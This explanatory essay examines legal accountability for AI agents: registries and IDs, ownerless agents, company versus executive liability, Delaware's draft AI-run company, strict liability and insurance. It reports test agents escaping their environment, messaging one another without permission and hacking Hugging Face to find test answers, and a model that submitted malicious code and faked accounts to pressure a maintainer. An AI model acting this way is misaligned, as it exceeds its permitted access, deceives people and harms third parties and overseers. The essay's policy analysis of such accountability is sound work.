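Shambaugh wants rules on AI identification, operators' liability and platforms' duties to enforce both. He also recognizes that, although the big AI companies can build safeguards into their own services, people can run open models on their own computers. They can change that software as they like, so no law can guarantee that it will keep an ID.

But an agent on a private computer still has to use other people's services to shop or publish, and those services can ask for an ID. The same applies to an agent from another country. A careless foreign registry could sell IDs to anyone, but websites could refuse them.

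Browser makers already use this kind of discipline. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for websites' identities, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. A few large banks, shops and platforms could put similar pressure on agent registries, but those companies would then have considerable power over whose agents may use the internet.

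Checking a person's identity also costs money, especially if she has no digital ID. Websites can get a basic certificate for free because a computer can check automatically that someone controls a web address. If registries charged £50 for each agent, a travel company would hardly notice, but a student with a weekend project might give up or leave her agent unregistered. Small websites would also struggle to run the checks themselves. The volunteers behind matplotlib, for example, would depend on GitHub to run them.

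The biggest obstacle to a voluntary scheme is that honest owners may lose by joining it, because an agent that identifies itself may be easier to block than one that passes for a person. Amazon could have blocked Perplexity's shopping assistant more easily if the assistant had identified itself, and Tom's openness didn't stop Wikipedia's editors from blocking it.

Hadfield and colleagues think their system could start with industry adoption, without a new law. This is plausible for payments, because shops have a reason to welcome agents with IDs: proof of the customer's permission makes a later dispute less likely. It is much less likely for blog posts and comments, where MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, would have gained nothing from registering.

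If GitHub had required an ID anyway, Shambaugh could have messaged the operator on the first day without learning the operator's name. If the operator had ignored the message, Shambaugh could have asked the registry to suspend the ID and a court to disclose the name. He would still have had to show that the operator was legally responsible for a post the operator apparently hadn't read. But a court could at least have asked why the agent was still running six days later.

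### Agents with no owner to find

An agent can lose its owner in ordinary ways. A man dies, and the agent on his prepaid server keeps sending emails. A start-up goes bankrupt, and nobody remembers that its agent is still placing orders. Hadfield and colleagues also worry about agents that run themselves on poorly monitored computers, with no person responsible for them.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a law article about agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. The article applies five legal doctrines to such agents, including negligence and strict liability, and finds that all five fail because there is nobody to hold liable. Making the agent a legal person would not solve this, because a court would have a defendant to name but no representative to appear, no money to pay damages and no way to stop the agent.

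The article proposes six requirements based on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and haulage companies: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and suspension. For the dead man's agent, financial responsibility and suspension would be most useful. An insurance policy bought at the start could still pay a victim, and someone with the power to suspend the agent could stop the emails. But both have to be in place before the owner disappears, so they would not help with an agent that nobody registered.

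Every agent still runs on a computer that belongs to somebody. The agent MJ Rathbun used a server, models from several companies and an account on GitHub. The server's host could have stopped the agent without knowing who operated it or understanding what it was doing. A law could require hosts to forward complaints to the customer and suspend the agent if nobody replied within, say, 24 hours, which would be enough to stop the dead man's emails.

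Hosts could also check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, partly because of concern about AI. These checks would not cover an agent running on someone's own laptop. Requiring hosts to act on complaints would encourage false ones. For example, a shop might try to shut down a rival's agents on the busiest day of the year. Hosts would need to give owners a quick way to object, and the law would need to penalise people who lied.

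Another approach is to refuse service to agents without an ID. A general ban would be hard to enforce, because a website can't easily tell a careful agent from a person. Hadfield and colleagues would set stricter requirements for risky actions such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or making biological materials. These are good places to check because there are relatively few banks and chip suppliers, many of them already verify their customers, and an agent with no owner would need both money and computing power to keep going. The paper warns that overly strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where there is less oversight and payments are hard to reverse. It suggests that AI companies train their models not to use cryptocurrencies without explicit human instruction, though someone with an open model could undo that training.

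### The comparison with stateless ships

Under Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention, a warship may stop and board a foreign ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality, meaning that no country is responsible for it. The boarding party first checks the ship's documents and may search further if it is still suspicious. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation. Under Article 92, a ship that switches between two flags for convenience may be treated as having no nationality.

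Under Article 110, only warships and other authorised government vessels may stop a ship for being stateless, and they need grounds for suspicion. Treating an unidentified agent like a stateless ship would therefore not allow just anyone to stop it. Countries also disagree about what a navy may do after boarding. American courts have held that any country may apply its laws to a stateless ship, while others think a country needs some further connection to the ship or the crime.

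The internet also has no equivalent of the high seas. Navies need Article 110 because a ship in mid-ocean is outside every country's territory, whereas an agent always runs on a computer inside some country. "Boarding" the agent would mean breaking into that computer, which is usually a crime and could seriously breach another country's sovereignty. The computer may also belong to a company that doesn't know the agent is there. A request to the host or the local police is slower but avoids these problems.

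Stopping an agent may not achieve much either because, unlike a seized ship, it may have a copy running in another country. Even at sea, the right to board can be hard to enforce when a powerful state objects. In May 2025 Estonia's navy tried to inspect the tanker *Jaguar*, which was heading for Russia without a valid flag. The crew refused to cooperate, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace, and the *Jaguar* sailed on.

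The law on agents could still borrow one feature of ship registration. A ship without a flag has no country to protest when a navy boards it, which gives shipowners a reason to register. If someone complained to the Lisbon assistant's host, the host would have to contact the registered user before suspending the assistant, unless the harm was urgent. If nobody had registered it, the host could suspend it immediately and keep its logs. The owner could ask for the assistant back, and for compensation if the complaint was false, but only by giving a name.

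## Would a company answer better than a named person?

A registry does not have to name a person. If the entry for the Lisbon assistant listed only the travel company, the user could still ask the company for her £960 back, and it would not have to name an employee as the responsible human.

### The case for the company

A company usually has more money than the people who work for it. The travel company could easily refund £960, but the same refund might cost its contractor's shift supervisor more than a week's pay. She could never compensate someone who had lost £2 million.

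The company also has more control. It chose the model behind the assistants, decided what they could do without asking, and hired a contractor that had one person watching 400 of them. If it has to pay for their mistakes, it has a reason to reconsider those decisions.

Company liability gives junior employees some protection too. If the company owes the money no matter who made the mistake, it can't avoid paying by proving that the employee supervising the agent missed an alert. But it can still dismiss her or blame her in public. Boeing paid the penalties over the 737 MAX, yet its agreement with prosecutors attributed the deception to two technical pilots.

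### When a fine is cheaper than stopping

The usual objection is that a company can treat fines as a cost of business. Suppose an AI company is running a risky test, and stopping it for a week would cost $5 million in lost time. If the test continues, the company's agents have a 2% chance of breaking into somebody's systems, which carries a $20 million fine. The expected fine is only $400,000, so continuing is much cheaper.

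The fine would have to exceed $250 million before stopping made financial sense. If regulators discovered only half of all break-ins, it would have to exceed $500 million.

Maximum fines vary widely. Airbus and Air France each received the maximum of €225,000 over Flight 447, which would deter nobody in this example. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

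Even a large fine on a company works only if it changes what somebody inside the company does. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing a test by Friday loses money if she stops it, while the shareholders pay the fine if she doesn't. She may also have left by the time the company is fined. A large enough fine gives directors a reason to change how they pay her, but penalizing her personally would be more direct.

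### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment it thought was isolated. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for answers to the test. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without help, days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

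OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face hack as a company. In SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf says OpenAI got in touch to take responsibility. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the incident "should never have occurred" but names no employee at fault. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that the chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke in the plural, saying "We had a significant security incident".

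OpenAI had missed some warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant the team's finding was. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

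It would have been unfair to blame all this on whoever was on duty in July. The company decided which tests to monitor and how warnings travelled between teams, so company responsibility suits the case well. But the case also supports the objection to company responsibility, because nobody with the power to stop the tests seems to have felt that doing so was their job. A company can accept responsibility as a whole, but it still needs particular people to stop a run. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can do that and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, the people responding should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

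Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Four days later Delangue described "good conversations" with OpenAI, but Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought it unclear whether the computing power would ever arrive. Delangue wanted to use it to help Hugging Face's users build defences against cyberattacks, so it would have been closer to a donation than to damages. Novak also took him to be hinting that his company was too small to fight a leading AI developer in court. A company's ability to pay damages is less useful to victims who can't afford to sue it.

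OpenAI had losses of its own. It paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. By early August it had also spent three million hours of chip time on the investigation. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) values that time at $4 million to $15 million, though it may have come from OpenAI's existing research budget. These losses give the company a reason to prevent another break-in, but they don't compensate Hugging Face or the four other services that OpenAI said its agents had breached.

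State officials have directed their demands at OpenAI as a company. In early August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding answers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the states told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack. Alabama then issued a subpoena. Officials seem to have singled out only one individual, Altman, who is named alongside OpenAI in the title of the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but the subpoena demands a response from the company.

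On 16 November California sued OpenAI, arguing that its practices are a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. The state calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

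Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue without a designated human, because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Federal prosecutors would find it much harder to convict an individual, because the federal hacking law requires intent and, by OpenAI's account, no human directed the attack.

### A test with two possible operators

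The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In one of its tests that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

The institute ran the test, but Anthropic made the model. Both have published investigations of the incident, and both titles treat it as the institute's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) nevertheless calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". No individual seems to have publicly accepted responsibility. The maintainer may have little to claim for except the time spent dealing with the fake accounts.

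Suppose instead that the code had got into the project and cost its users $100,000. According to Anthropic, the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. If the institute could have disconnected the internet and didn't, that is a strong reason for it to pay.

But the institute also replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although it frequently called such an attack harmful when asked separately. So a clearer warning from the tester would probably not have helped, and only Anthropic could have trained the model differently.

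Making "the company" responsible doesn't settle this case, because two organisations are involved and one isn't a company. The law could let the users recover the whole $100,000 from either organisation and leave the two to divide the bill. The organisations could also agree on the division before a test starts. It is even more important that they agree beforehand who will stop the test, since each may otherwise assume the other is watching.

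On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act. If they are right, the possible €300 million fine would not apply to tests of this kind.

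### Delaware's company run by an AI agent

OpenAI existed long before its agents hacked anyone, but officials in Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, want to allow a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage from the start. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), calls it an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AIC could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and do any lawful business except banking.

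Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, which could be a human or a Delaware company but not another AIC. The member's name would go on a public record. The member would also have to give the name of an individual representative to the AIC's registered agent, the firm that accepts legal documents for it. That gives victims someone to contact, but the draft does not require the representative to monitor the AI agent.

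The member must put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC must have enough capital for its type of business and be able to pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum that Delaware's Secretary of State would set. The AI agent must also keep a signed record of every action it takes.

In return, the member gets a liability shield. The AIC alone owes its debts, and as long as it was adequately capitalised when it acted, a victim can't make the member pay by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's tool. The member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The member also remains liable for its own misconduct under other laws.

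One clause would make lawsuits easier by having courts presume that the AI agent intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person could have foreseen. Someone suing an AIC would not have to find a guilty manager, whereas the prosecution over the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* failed because prosecutors could not prove that a senior manager was personally guilty.

At first, AICs could operate only in a supervised trial. A committee that includes the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would choose the participants and could exempt them from particular state rules. Each test could last up to two years. Only companies and other organisations could apply, so in practice no human could be a member during the trial. The AIC could deal only with organisations, and would have to tell them who was behind it, that the shield existed, when the test would end and how to complain.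 The member would have to be able to shut the agent down, and the state could end the test and dissolve the AIC.

### $50,000 of capital and a $2 million loss

Suppose a small Delaware software company forms an AIC to maintain other companies' databases. The Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $40,000, and the software company puts in $50,000. The AI agent then deletes a wholesaler's order records, and the wholesaler loses $2 million.

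If the liability shield holds, the wholesaler can collect at most $50,000, or 2.5% of its loss. It would collect slightly less if the AIC still owed its $1,000 annual tax, which is paid first in an insolvency.

The wholesaler could try to get around the liability shield. It might argue that $50,000 was too little capital for a business that could destroy $2 million worth of records overnight. If the AIC's stated purpose covered only sales forecasts, the wholesaler could argue that the software company knew the AIC was also doing database work. Or it could sue the software company for its own carelessness in launching an agent that kept no backups.

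The wholesaler might not need any of these arguments. Under another clause, the member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor can enforce this duty. After the accident the AIC has $50,000 and owes $2 million. It would need more than $2.04 million in assets to count as adequately capitalised, so the software company would have to add just over $1.99 million, and the wholesaler could recover its whole loss.

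If courts read the clause this way, the liability shield would be nearly worthless. They might not, because the draft also provides that a member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, who writes for a blog by business law professors, questions whether an AIC would give the intended protection. The duty to add money is a good reason for doubt, though it may not be Lipton's reason. Jenkins raises a more basic objection, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of such a company from liability at all.

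Winning the argument may not get the wholesaler paid, either. The software company would have had to prove that it had adequate capital when it applied for the trial, but it may not have $1.99 million now. Its shareholders are not normally liable for its debts, so there could be two layers of limited liability between the wholesaler and any human.

### Why Delaware wants it

In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026), Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on companies run by AI would fail and push the activity offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They would rather give victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Spotlight Delaware quotes Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the proposal, as saying that agents are already doing business and that no clear party is accountable when something goes wrong.

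Having a clear party to sue helps only if that party has money. Current law already tends to attribute an agent's acts to whoever used it, so the wholesaler might have had a claim against the software company without the new law. On the other hand, the software company could already have put the agent in an ordinary limited liability company, for which Delaware sets no minimum capital. An AIC with $50,000 and a full set of records is a modest improvement on that.

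The sponsors also have interests of their own. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told a meeting in June that a new type of company could be a "huge benefit" to the state's revenues, about a third of which already come from company taxes and fees. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, describes the shield as the incentive to take part. When Spotlight Delaware asked him whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" but doubted that any company would try.

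The project began with a resolution that Delaware's governor signed in July 2025. According to Spotlight Delaware, the legislature will not consider the bill before 2027.

### Paying without proof of fault

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to show only that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, not that OpenAI should have foreseen it. In October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that, according to Lopez, would make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack into other people's systems.

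Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court might never think to ask about. A company that pays for every break-in has a reason to consider whether to run a dangerous test at all, not just how carefully to run it.

Having to pay for accidents can also discourage useful tests. The UK institute looks for dangerous behaviour so that developers can correct it before it harms the public. If the institute had to pay for every accident its tests caused, it might test less, and more accidents might happen after release. Governments could cover the cost of accidents in public safety tests, so that victims are compensated and the tests continue.

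But strict liability does nothing for the wholesaler if the AIC has only $50,000.

### Making somebody insure it

Compulsory insurance would help with that. The Delaware draft allows an AIC to buy insurance covering its members for liability connected with their membership, but does not require it. *Brave New World*, a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about insurance for company directors and officers, describes the AIC as arguably "an entirely new challenge" for that industry.

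If the AIC has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. An insurer might charge $30,000 to cover that loss and its own costs. If daily backups reduced the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $2,000, and the insurer could charge much less. The software company would then have a financial reason to make backups before anything went wrong. Insurers might also refuse to cover the most dangerous agents, which would keep those agents out of business.

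AI agents are hard to insure because many can fail at once. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would expect about ten claims a year, costing $20 million, and would collect $30 million in premiums. But if many of the agents run on the same model, one faulty update could cause 100 losses in a night. The insurer would owe $200 million, almost seven years' premiums. Insurers also have little history for estimating the chance of a loss, so they may charge too much or set low caps on payouts.

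Oil shipping combines strict liability with insurance. Under a 1992 treaty, the owner of a tanker is liable for oil pollution without proof of fault, with a few exceptions and up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. Large tankers must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. If that isn't enough, or the owner can't pay, an international fund can compensate them, up to a higher limit. Companies that receive oil by sea pay for the fund. A similar levy on AI developers could pay for very large losses, and perhaps for harm by agents that nobody can trace.

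With a $2 million insurance policy, the wholesaler would get its money however the courts interpreted the Delaware shield. The insurer, rather than the wholesaler, would ask the software company why there were no backups.

### A company that pays and an executive who can stop

Insurance pays victims, but it can also give a company less reason to prevent accidents. Naming a responsible executive could give that person a personal reason to prevent them, as the accountable manager role does at European airlines.

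Existing law seldom makes executives or directors pay. In Delaware, shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company, but they must show a "sustained or systematic failure", according to a court ruling quoted in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided such a claim about AI as of May 2026. Any damages would normally go to the company, not to outsiders such as Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General has tried a more direct approach, suing over ChatGPT to hold both OpenAI and Altman liable and accusing Altman of "reckless and willful conduct".

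A narrower rule would be fairer. The law could require an AI developer to name an executive who approves dangerous tests, controls the budget for monitoring them and has the authority to stop them. She would face a penalty for breaching specific duties, such as starting a test without the required monitoring, but not for every break-in. The company would still owe the victims compensation, so it could not save money by blaming her.

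If OpenAI had named a person responsible for the agents, the team that noticed the agents' messages in May would have known whom to tell, much as a ship's officers can contact the designated person ashore. OpenAI's named person might have misjudged the warning, as others there did. But if she had understood it and let the tests continue unmonitored, she would have had to answer for that decision herself, while OpenAI paid Hugging Face.
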